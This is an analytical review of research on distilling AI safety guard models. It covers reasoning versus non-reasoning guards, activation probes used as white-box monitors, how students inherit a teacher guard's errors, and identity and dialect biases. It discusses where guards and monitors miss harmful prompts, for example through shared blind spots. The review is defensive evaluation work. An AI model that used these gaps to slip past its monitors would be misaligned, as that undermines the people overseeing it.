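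Reasoning also made the guard's probabilities less useful. Na set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe items. At those thresholds, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught only 10.1%. By the time the reasoning guard outputs its verdict, its probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so it ranks the items poorly. A student trained on those probabilities would gain little over one trained on hard labels.

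These results are compatible with the NVIDIA findings. Na used standard public tests, where the guard makes one fairly simple decision under a familiar policy. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that have several steps or rules that combine.

### Training with reasoning and running without it

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to keep any benefit of reasoning without the delay. For each example, their teacher, the general-purpose language model GLM-5.1, wrote its reasoning, then the user's intent (normal, risky or attack), the harm category and a verdict.

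An example stayed in the dataset if the teacher's label matched the existing one. Otherwise, the teacher classified it three more times. If all three runs agreed on a new label, human experts confirmed the change or removed the example. If the runs disagreed, the example was labeled "borderline". After filtering and balancing, 811,897 of 1.9 million examples remained.

The experts reviewed only examples on which the teacher and the dataset disagreed, so any mistake that the two shared went into the training data uncorrected. Reviewing only disagreements leaves shared mistakes in a test set for the same reason.

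The student was a 4B Qwen3 model. Every score below comes from running it without reasoning, whatever its training.

| Training | Prompt F1 | Reply F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intent labels, no reasoning | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Intent labels, no reasoning | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Reasoning on every example | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Reasoning on half the examples | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
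| Reasoning on all borderline examples and half the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| The previous row, plus more training on items it always got wrong | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| The previous row, plus preference training on items it sometimes got wrong | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

Training with reasoning on every example lowered the score by 2.8 points compared with training on intent labels alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and use, because the student learned to reason before answering but then had to answer immediately. Na's guards didn't have this problem because they answered in the format they were trained on.

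Including reasoning with the borderline examples raised the average score by 0.4 points over training without reasoning, with a gain on replies and a small loss on prompts. It also beat including reasoning with a random half of the data by a surprisingly large 2 points. As described, the two training sets differ mainly in whether about 22,000 more borderline examples, under 3% of the data, include reasoning. Either those examples are unusually valuable or scores vary a good deal from run to run. Liu and colleagues don't report the repeated runs needed to show which.

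Most of the improvement came from the last stage. The student had answered each training example three times. Where it was right once or twice, its correct and incorrect answers were paired, and further training made the correct answer more likely relative to the incorrect one. The answers included reasoning, and Liu and colleagues did not test this stage with labels alone. Practising on difficult examples might therefore have produced the 1.4-point gain even without reasoning.

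Giving a student extra practice on difficult examples is also risky when the labels come from a teacher. The teacher had probably mislabelled some of the examples on which the student always disagreed with it, and extra training on those would teach the student the teacher's mistakes more thoroughly.

The final model's lead over the 8B Qwen3Guard is also less certain than it looks. Liu and colleagues report an average F1 score on prompts of 0.886 for their model and 0.852 for Qwen3Guard. They intended to use each baseline's better mode on each test, but they list Qwen3Guard at 0.617 on ToxicChat and 0.685 on OpenAI's test, while Qwen reports 0.828 and 0.813 in the better mode. Using Qwen's figures raises Qwen3Guard's average to about 0.885, which almost eliminates the lead. This is only a rough check because the two teams' test setups may differ.

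### Random errors in the labels

Na also tested how well LeanGuard copes with wrong labels, by flipping a share of the training labels at random.

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard F1 | T5 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost about 1.5. Na presents this as evidence that a guard doesn't need to be large or to reason to be robust. But both models trained on verdicts alone, so the test doesn't show how the same label errors would affect a guard that reasons.

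The theory predicts LeanGuard's tolerance of scattered label errors, since even with 30% of labels flipped, most labels on similar prompts are still right.

A teacher's errors usually follow a pattern, unlike random label flips. Flipping 10% of Na's labels scatters about 12,700 errors across the training data. A teacher with the same error rate might make most of its errors on harmful requests framed as fiction, and its student would learn to classify those requests as safe.

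The damage might also not show in the average score. If fictional framings were rare in the tests, F1 would barely change, and a team might conclude that its student had tolerated 10% label errors. Experimenters could imitate a flawed teacher better by flipping the labels of one recognizable kind of prompt and reporting the student's recall on that kind separately.

### Probes on internal activations

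The students that need the least compute are probes, small classifiers that take a chatbot's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the chatbot produces and passes to the next layer while it writes a reply. Because the chatbot already computes them, a probe doesn't need a second language model running alongside the chatbot.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict Llama Guard 3's verdicts. They took 1,000 prompts each from BeaverTails and ToxicChat and had six chatbots from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answer them. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled every answer. For each chatbot, they trained the probe on 600 of the answers and used 200 for the final test.

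A probe normally works only on the chatbot it was trained on. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and activations per layer, but they arrange their information differently. An ordinary probe moved between them did no better than chance.

Bakker and Louizos solved this by describing each answer through its relation to a fixed set of prompts, called anchors. They ran the same 600 anchors through every chatbot. For an answer with activations $u$ and an anchor with activations $v$, the distance between them is the angle

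$$s(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Each answer becomes a list of 600 angles, regardless of the chatbot's size. If two chatbots represent a given answer as similar to the same anchors, their lists will be similar, and a probe trained on one should work on the other. Moving to a new chatbot requires running the anchors through it once, with no new labels.

The scores are AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random unsafe answer above a random safe one. Guessing gives 50%. In the transferred rows, the probe comes from whichever of the other chatbots seemed most reliable before testing.

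| Probe | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same chatbot | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| With anchors, same chatbot | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| Transferred among the six chatbots | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Transferred to OLMo 3 7B | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Transferred to Gemma 3 12B | 63.0% | 72.6% |
| Transferred to GPT-OSS 20B | 57.5% | 66.9% |

Using anchors reduced performance only slightly on the same chatbot. Transfer worked fairly well among the six original chatbots, unevenly for OLMo, and poorly for the other two. The BeaverTails figures for the new families are unreliable because Llama Guard labeled only 1% to 5% of those chatbots' answers unsafe. A test of 200 answers would contain two to ten unsafe ones, and one OLMo test contained none. The losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured recall at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is closer to how an operator would use a probe.

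When both the prompts and the chatbot changed, probes trained on ToxicChat scored 79.6% on BeaverTails, while those trained on BeaverTails scored 65.1% on ToxicChat. ToxicChat's prompts from real users were further from the BeaverTails anchors, which probably explains part of the difference.

All these scores measure agreement with Llama Guard 3, whose verdicts served as both the training labels and the test labels. A probe is therefore scored as correct when it repeats Llama Guard's mistakes. The datasets have their own safety labels, but not for the answers that these chatbots wrote.

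The transfer results still suggest that different chatbot families represent whatever Llama Guard responds to in partly compatible ways. But a probe that transfers well would also carry Llama Guard's blind spots to each new chatbot, whose operator might not know that Llama Guard was involved. To measure safety, people would have to label a sample of the answers.

Another experiment in the paper used independent labels. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on 315 XSTest prompts, using the test's own labels for which prompts were unsafe, and then fine-tuned the chatbots or reduced their numerical precision. Probes with anchors kept more of their accuracy on the remaining 135 prompts than ordinary probes did. The training labels did not come from a guard model, so the accuracy of a probe distilled from Llama Guard remains unmeasured.

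## Error analysis: which of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats

Identifying which of a teacher's mistakes a student repeats requires both models' classifications of the same prompts and a gold label for each prompt. The Llama Guard probes had no gold labels, and the HarmAug and Meta teams published only overall scores. The August 2026 study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues comes closer to this kind of analysis. The researchers trained six small students on labels from Llama Guard 3 8B, then checked the students for some of the teacher's known errors.

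### One teacher and six students

The roughly 97,000 training prompts came from 19 public datasets. Llama Guard labeled each prompt "safe" or "unsafe" and gave each unsafe prompt a hazard code, which a fixed table converted into one of seven harm categories. The students learned from these hard labels.

In the trial used to choose the teacher, the 8B Llama Guard 3 had a macro-F1 of 0.517 and flagged 6.8% of the harmless prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues didn't try anything larger because their graphics card couldn't run it efficiently. They rejected the 1B Llama Guard 3 partly because it rarely used the self-harm and sensitive-information categories. That reason looks weak in hindsight, since the 1B guard did better than the 8B guard on sensitive information in the final results, with an F1 of 0.417 compared with 0.389.

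The simplest student is a logistic regression on counts of words and short character strings. TextCNN and BiLSTM are small neural networks with no pretraining. MiniLM and DistilBERT are compressed BERT-style models pretrained on text. The largest student, Qwen2.5, generates its classification as text.

The table gives each model's macro-F1 on 1,176 plainly worded harmful prompts and 3,000 adversarial ones, and the share of 600 harmless prompts it flagged. The ranges are 95% intervals. The last column is the median time per prompt on a six-core desktop processor.

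| Model | Parameters | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | False alarms | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8B | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) | not timed |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1B | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) | not timed |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) | 128 ms |
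| DistilBERT | 66M | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22M | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) | 8 ms |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) | 1 ms |
| BiLSTM | 4M | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) | 1 ms |
| TextCNN | 4M | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) | 0.4 ms |

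On the plain prompts, the teacher scores higher than every student, but its interval overlaps with those of the best four. On the adversarial prompts, DistilBERT scores higher than the teacher, but their intervals also overlap, so the paper claims only that DistilBERT matches the teacher.

The word-count model has the best student score on plain prompts, but those prompts are all harmful, so a model that flags too readily loses points only when it picks the wrong category. The word-count model also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, which this score doesn't count.

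On two virtual processor cores, about what a small rented server offers, DistilBERT took 28 milliseconds and Qwen took 179. The Qwen version timed here used 8-bit weights and scored 0.467 on the plain prompts instead of 0.503. DistilBERT is therefore the better choice for a machine without a graphics card, unless avoiding false alarms matters most.

### Rebalancing the categories

About 68% of the teacher's labels were "safe", and only about 1,300 prompts had the self-harm label. A student can get a low loss on such data by almost never predicting self-harm. To prevent this, da Cruz Filho and colleagues multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by a weight

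$$w=\min\left(12,\ \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{without}}}{n_{\text{with}}}}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{with}}$ and $n_{\text{without}}$ are the numbers of prompts with and without that label. For self-harm across the whole corpus, $w$ is about $\sqrt{96{,}000/1{,}300}\approx8.6$.

The weight changes which of the teacher's mistakes a student copies. If the teacher gives the self-harm label to a share $\tilde\eta$ of similar prompts, the weighted loss is lowest at

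$$q^{*}=\frac{w\,\tilde\eta}{w\,\tilde\eta+1-\tilde\eta}$$

which is above 0.5 whenever $\tilde\eta$ is above $1/(1+w)$, or about 10%. An unweighted student learns the teacher's majority verdict on each kind of prompt. The weighted student predicts self-harm even if the teacher did so on only one in eight similar prompts. This can repair many of the teacher's misses, but it can also turn an occasional false alarm into a consistent one.

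Da Cruz Filho and colleagues then retrained TextCNN, changing one part of the recipe at a time.

| Training | Macro-F1, plain prompts | Self-harm F1 | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.422 | 0.573 | 48.7% | 16.7% |
| No rebalancing | 0.251 | 0.196 | 26.0% | 9.0% |
| No label overrides | 0.443 | 0.623 | 47.8% | 17.3% |
| 22,332 extra prompts with non-commercial licences | 0.427 | 0.645 | 50.0% | 19.3% |

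Rebalancing was the only change that made a decisive difference. Without it, recall and false alarms both fell by almost half, as would be expected if the student flagged less of everything. Lowering the thresholds for rare categories after ordinary training might have worked just as well, but the study kept every threshold at 0.5.

The other differences are too small to interpret. Each row comes from a single run, and TextCNN scored 0.451 on the plain prompts in the main results but 0.422 here. That gap is larger than the effect of either of the other two changes.

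### Overriding the teacher's labels

Two mistakes by the teacher, Llama Guard, were visible in the training data. One dataset consists of 1,711 synthetic financial texts containing personal details, and Llama Guard flagged too few of them as sensitive information. Two others, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so any "safe" verdict on them is wrong.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected both kinds of error with label overrides, which replace the teacher's label during training but leave the stored copy unchanged. They added the sensitive-information label to all 1,711 financial texts. They then ran the 1B Llama Guard on each harmful request that the teacher had marked safe and, if that gave no harm label, looked for a category in the dataset's own annotations. The 1B guard flagged about 140 of these requests, more than half of those the larger teacher had missed. The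 annotations supplied labels for another 11, and the researchers dropped the remaining 90.

Removing the overrides barely changed TextCNN's scores, partly because the overrides affect at most about 1,950 of the 75,112 labels, or 2.6%. Another reason is that the published comparison leaves out the F1 for sensitive information, the category that most of the overrides were meant to fix. That score might not have changed much either, because a test prompt asking for someone's private details probably looks quite different from a synthetic bank record.

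The small change in the scores therefore doesn't show that the teacher's blind spot was harmless. A better test would hold back some of the financial texts and compare how many a student flags with and without the overrides.

Overrides also require knowing the right answer in advance, which the design of these three datasets happened to provide. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge that the students inherit the teacher's other blind spots, but don't measure how many.

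### One category per prompt

A prompt can break more than one rule. For example, a message that threatens a named person and gives out their home address belongs under both physical harm and sensitive information. Llama Guard can list several categories, but only 13 of its 25,997 unsafe labels on the commercially usable data had two, and none did on the rest of the data.

Qwen copied the teacher's tendency to give only one category and never gave two to any test prompt. The students with a separate output for each category learned from the same labels but gave two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. Each of their outputs can cross the threshold independently, whereas Qwen learned to write its answer in the teacher's format.

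A student's design can therefore determine whether it repeats a teacher's mistake. The extra categories aren't necessarily correct, however, and the test can't show whether they are. Every gold prompt has exactly one category, so a student loses points for adding a second one even when it is correct.

### Harmful advice

Every model did badly on harmful advice. Over the whole test, F1 was about 0.20 and recall about 0.14. The models usually labeled these prompts as safe or as illicit acts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the failure to the category rather than the models, because it appeared in models from 4 million to 8 billion parameters.

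The conclusion is plausible, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks. All six students learned from the same teacher's labels, so they would share this failure even if the category were clear. The 1B Llama Guard did not learn from those labels, but it comes from the same developer as the teacher and uses the same hazard codes.

The conversion table gives better evidence that the taxonomy is at fault. Llama Guard's code for specialized advice covers medical, legal and financial matters. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues widened the category to include other harmful advice, for which Llama Guard has no code. The teacher could hardly ever put such a prompt in the right category, so its students had almost no correct examples to learn from. On the plain prompts, which follow the original definition, the teacher's F1 was 0.416, about twice its score on the whole test. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues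 propose returning to the narrower definition and filing advice on how to commit a crime under that crime.

The plain prompts also allow a rough check for inheritance, because the two Llama Guards have different strengths.

| F1 on plain prompts | 8B guard (teacher) | 1B guard | Qwen2.5 | DistilBERT | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
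| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |

The teacher and the 1B guard differ most on physical harm and on hate and defamation. All three students beat the 1B guard on physical harm, where the teacher is stronger, and fall well below it on hate and defamation, where the teacher is weaker. A lack of capacity wouldn't produce both results, so the students probably picked up the teacher's weakness on hate along with its strength on physical harm. The evidence is only suggestive, since each category has 200 prompts and the paper gives no intervals for single categories.

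### Where the students differ from the teacher

The smaller students made many mistakes that their teacher didn't. MiniLM flagged 124 of the 600 harmless prompts and the teacher flagged 29, so at least 95 of MiniLM's false alarms were new. DistilBERT flagged 62, so at least 33 of its false alarms were new.

Qwen flagged only 23. The paper's conclusion presents this as an improvement over both Llama Guards, but the intervals support an improvement only over the 1B guard. Qwen's interval (2.3% to 5.3%) overlaps with that of the teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B (3.2% to 6.5%).

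The paper doesn't report how many errors the two models share. Both judged the same 600 prompts, so the overlap would show more clearly than the intervals whether the difference between them is due to chance. If all 23 of Qwen's false alarms were among the teacher's 29, the student avoided six of the teacher's mistakes and added none, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. If none were, the student avoided all 29 but made 23 new ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

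The harmless prompts also came from some of the same datasets as the training prompts, which gave every student an advantage over the teacher. That can't fully explain Qwen's result, because the other five students had the same advantage and still raised at least twice as many false alarms as the teacher.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues suggest that rebalancing, together with so many harmless training prompts, taught Qwen a sharper boundary. But in their test on TextCNN, removing the rebalancing lowered the false alarms, which suggests that rebalancing raises them. The paper doesn't explain how the rebalancing weights worked for Qwen, which writes its verdict as text. If the weights had less effect on Qwen, that could explain why it flagged so little.

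The totals are even less informative about missed harmful prompts. Of the 5,761 harmful prompts, the teacher missed 1,520, Qwen 1,683 and DistilBERT 1,319. DistilBERT must have caught at least 201 that the teacher missed, and Qwen must have missed at least 163 that the teacher caught. But Qwen's misses could include all 1,520 of the teacher's or none of them. If Qwen's misses were unrelated to the teacher's, the two would share about 444. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues saved every model's verdict on every test prompt, so they could count the actual overlap without rerunning any model.

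### Separating three sources of error

A shared mistake isn't necessarily an inherited one. The student's mistakes can come from three sources:

- **Inherited errors** come from the teacher's labels. A student with better labels wouldn't make them.
- **Added errors** come from making the model smaller or less precise. Qwen's drop from 0.503 to 0.467 after conversion to 8-bit weights is an example, since the labels stayed the same.
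- **Taxonomy errors** arise when the categories are unclear or when the teacher and the test define them differently.

To separate them, a team needs a control, which is a copy of the student trained on the same prompts with independent labels. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, developed a measure that suits this comparison. They take only the inputs that the teacher gets wrong and calculate

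$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}}=A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student})-A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control})$$

where $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of those inputs on which a model gives the same wrong answer as the teacher. They calculate $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ in the same way from the inputs that the teacher gets right.

Suppose a DistilBERT student trained on the teacher's labels repeats 1,100 of the teacher's 1,520 misses, while an identical DistilBERT trained on human labels misses 700 of those 1,520 prompts. About 400 misses then come from the teacher's labels, and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is 400/1,520, or 0.26. The other 700 need further tests. If a larger model trained on the human labels catches some of them, the student was too small to catch those. If people can't agree on the right category for the rest, the taxonomy is probably the cause.

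HarmAug's teacher and student misjudged the same encoded prompts, and Meta's compressed guard raised extra false alarms in other languages. Neither result came with such a control, so the source of these errors remains uncertain.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on images, sounds and text, and most students were the same size as their teachers. The controls were models trained without a teacher and models trained on a target that gave every class the same probability. When distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones.

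This imbalance arises partly because a control already gets right most of what a good teacher gets right, so their agreement on those answers has little room to rise. The result still matters for guards, because the extra similarity a student gets from its teacher may consist largely of shared mistakes.

In one comparison of image classifiers, students repeated more of their teacher's mistakes when the teacher fitted its training data less closely. The first teacher had almost memorized its training data, and its students' agreement with its wrong answers rose by only about 0.2 points. The second teacher, trained on distorted images, was more accurate on new images, but its students' agreement with its wrong answers rose by about 12 points.

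The first teacher's outputs on the training images nearly matched the correct labels, so its students had few errors to copy. A guard that labels prompts it has never seen is more like the second teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues also deliberately trained a teacher to make one specific mistake, and its students learned it through distillation.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) used a similar design to study shortcuts, such as labeling two sentences as having the same meaning because they share many words. It compared each student with its teacher and with a model of the same size trained without a teacher. The students relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, as measured by the gap between accuracy on ordinary examples and accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails.

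Compared with the models that had no teacher, the distilled students did better on ordinary examples and about the same on difficult ones, so the gap between the two widened. A better teacher didn't reliably narrow it. For the smallest student, using a teacher one size larger widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. A guard that treats the word "kill" as a sign of danger is using the same kind of shortcut, so a team could see its student's F1 rise while the student still flags questions about how to kill a frozen program.

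### Uneven losses across groups

Earlier work on images found that a smaller model can keep its average accuracy while losing much more accuracy on some groups than on others. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a classifier to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities and then removed up to 99% of its weights. With 95% removed, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false-positive rate rose by 50% for men and by 6% for women. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images.

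The 50% is a relative increase, from about 0.9% to 1.4%. After compression, the share of blond men that the classifier missed rose from about 63% to 68%, and the share of blond women it missed rose from 19% to 27%. So compression did affect the groups unequally, but which group it harmed more depends on the type of error.

Hooker and colleagues also proposed a way to find the affected images without group labels. They trained 30 full models and 30 compressed ones, then selected the images on which the two sets usually gave different answers. Underrepresented groups made up a larger share of these images than of the whole dataset. A guard team could do the same with prompts, but this would reveal only the errors that compression changed and would miss those that the teacher and student share.

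According to *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), careful pruning with extra training can remove up to 90% of the weights without adding bias.

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) studied the same question about distillation by comparing distilled students with identical models trained only on the dataset's labels. Differences between the two show the effect of having a teacher. The first three rows below are image tasks, and the last is predicting people's income from census data.

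| Dataset | Average accuracy, in points | Hardest groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.4 | −2.6 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.9 | +2.5 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100, some classes made rare | +2.2 | −1.5 (ten worst classes) |
| UCI Adult | +3.1 | −5.9 (Asian men), −2.4 (Black women) |

On the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes, the teacher was often confidently wrong on the classes where the students did worst, and the students were generally even less accurate than the teacher on those classes. On the ordinary CIFAR-100, where every class had plenty of examples, distillation helped the worst classes too.

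Lukasik and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the teacher a separate weight for each class, based on how well it does on held-out examples. With two classes, their rule for the teacher's weight ($1-\lambda$ in the distillation loss) simplifies to

$$1-\lambda_y=\max(0,\ 2\bar p_y-1)$$

where $\bar p_y$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to the correct answer in class $y$. A teacher with an average of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one at or below 0.5 gets no weight at all. On the CIFAR-100 version with rare classes, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2% and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%.

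A guard team could apply the rule to a specific kind of prompt, such as harmful requests framed as fiction. The team would need held-out gold labels to measure the teacher's accuracy on those prompts, and reliable training labels to replace the teacher's. Label overrides are a crude version of the same idea because they set the teacher's weight to zero on data where it is known to be wrong.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that other common remedies, such as raising the temperature or discarding labels the teacher is unsure of, still train the student to imitate the teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) warns that distillation can change a language model's social biases in ways that standard scores don't show.

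### Identity and dialect

Recent audits have found that guards, including the one that taught these students, treat text about different groups of people very differently. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 8B and two other guards on sentences from the web and recorded the share that each flagged.

| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 8B | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard 8B |
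|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

The rates are so high because this part of the data contains only sentences that at least one older content filter had already flagged. The comparison also doesn't control for content. A list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, so many of them may come from pornographic or escort websites, and the guards may have responded to the sexual content rather than the region.

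Two annotators reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guards flagged. However, they were judging whether a sentence should stay in a language model's training data, not whether a chatbot user's message is unsafe. Stranisci and colleagues also chose many sentences because the filters and guards disagreed on them. The audit is good evidence that the guards flag mentions of some groups more often, but it can't show how much of the difference is unjustified.

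*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and five other language-model systems could tell when a slur is an insult and when it is a friendly greeting. Each of the 300 test posts contained one of three slurs, and members of the targeted communities had labelled its use as reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably matched the communities' labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers.

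The annotators had an advantage because they were told in the question to assume that the author belonged to the community. Chance and Chang also counted any "unsafe" output from Llama Guard as classifying the slur as derogatory, even if the guard had flagged something else in the post.

Dialect can affect accuracy even when a text contains no slurs. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on prompts rewritten in several dialects, and on prompts with a similar number of random typos. Some dialects changed the filters' error rates substantially, but the typos had almost no effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the results. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on mainstream American English.

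None of these studies trained a student on the guard it audited, and **no published study appears to have traced an identity or dialect bias from a guard to its student.** The closest evidence comes from classifiers trained on human labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, who found that labels in widely used hate-speech datasets were biased against African American English and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. A guard's labels could pass on a bias in the same way, and according to the theory of systematic errors, they would if the student can recognize the dialect or the group.

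A direct test would take fairly little computing power, because the students are small. A team could write pairs of harmless prompts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, and measure the difference in false alarms for the teacher, its student and a control, which is an identical student trained on independent labels. Those labels would need checking for the same bias. Labels from another guard wouldn't be safe to use, since all three guards in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues flagged transgender people and women more often, and a control trained on any of them might learn the same pattern.

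## Audits of the labels that teachers and benchmarks supply

A control trained on independent labels is only as good as those labels, which most teams would take from public safety datasets. Several teams have audited such datasets and disagreed with many of the labels, but language models did much of the checking, and some of the auditors were promoting their own guard models.

### One model as the auditor

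In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a guard that FutureAGI built for businesses. They combined public datasets with some private company data and reduced every label to "Passed" or "Failed". An initial manual check suggested that many labels reflected keywords rather than meaning, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, write out its reasoning about each item and propose a label.

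Gemini changed 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels, 9,738 from Failed to Passed and 341 from Passed to Failed. If the paper's class counts reflect these changes, Gemini changed about 32% of the original Failed labels and 2% of the original Passed labels.

The disagreement rate on 17,004 images was almost the same, at 20.3%, but the team accepted only changes from Passed to Failed, whereas for text it accepted changes in both directions. The image rule removes the teacher's misses from the data but not its false alarms.

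The three authors reviewed only samples of Gemini's proposed changes, over several rounds, and they don't report how many they reviewed or how often they agreed.

The 48,218 texts include the test set, so Gemini evidently revised the test labels too. FutureAGI trained its guard on Gemini's labels and explanations, so the guard's reported lead over WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4.1 partly reflects how closely its labels match Gemini's.

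A full human audit of a different dataset changed far less. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Five members of the team that built it reviewed the records, with two checking each one and a third settling disagreements. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on 5 records but revised 165 finer labels, such as the type of harm. The team had generated its own records and filtered them before the audit, which probably explains much of the difference. The reviewers also saw the existing labels, and people tend to accept labels they are shown.

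### High agreement on mostly safe items

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard to measure whether a training method made a chatbot safer. The paper checked Llama Guard by having a judge based on a DeepSeek model label the same 400 replies.

| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

Llama Guard and the second judge agreed on 90% of the replies, mostly because both labeled the great majority safe. Of the 62 replies that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, the second judge labeled only 36 unsafe, and the F1 between the two models was 0.65.

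The size of the paper's result depends on the judge. Llama Guard rated 252 replies unsafe before training and safe after it. The DeepSeek judge also rated 246 of the new replies safe, but in 100 of those cases it rated the old reply safe too. By both judges' ratings, then, 146 replies improved, and there are no human labels to show which judge is right about the other 106.

### What a vote can repair

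Using several teachers is a common remedy for the mistakes of one. Suppose three judges each miss 20 of 100 unsafe prompts. If their misses are independent, a majority vote is wrong with probability

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104$$

so the vote misses about 10 prompts, half as many as a single judge.

Now suppose that 5 of the 100 prompts have a form that none of the judges recognizes as harmful. Each judge's other 15 misses are scattered independently among the remaining 95 prompts. Every judge still misses 20, but with $m=15/95$ the vote misses

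$$5+95\,\big(3m^2(1-m)+m^3\big)\approx 11.4$$

| Per 100 unsafe prompts | Majority misses | All three miss | Judges split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10.4 | 0.8 | 48.0 |
| 5 misses shared | 11.4 | 5.4 | 37.9 |
| All 20 misses shared | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues measured among ten judges. The majority vote gets only slightly worse, but unanimous misses rise almost sevenfold, and a team is least likely to question those labels. The judges also split less often, so they look more reliable.

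If people correct every split, 0.8 misses remain in the first case and 5.4 in the second. The third case has no splits to correct, so all 20 misses stay in the data.

A vote among several labelers is less useful for training labels than for test labels, because a student model already averages out some of a single teacher's random mistakes.

### Three language models and human adjudicators

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) present GuardZoo, a benchmark that contains 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, relabelled under one taxonomy of 15 harm categories. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each judged whether a conversation was safe and, if they judged it unsafe, listed the harm categories. The researchers accepted a label only if all three models, rather than a majority, agreed on both the verdict and the categories.

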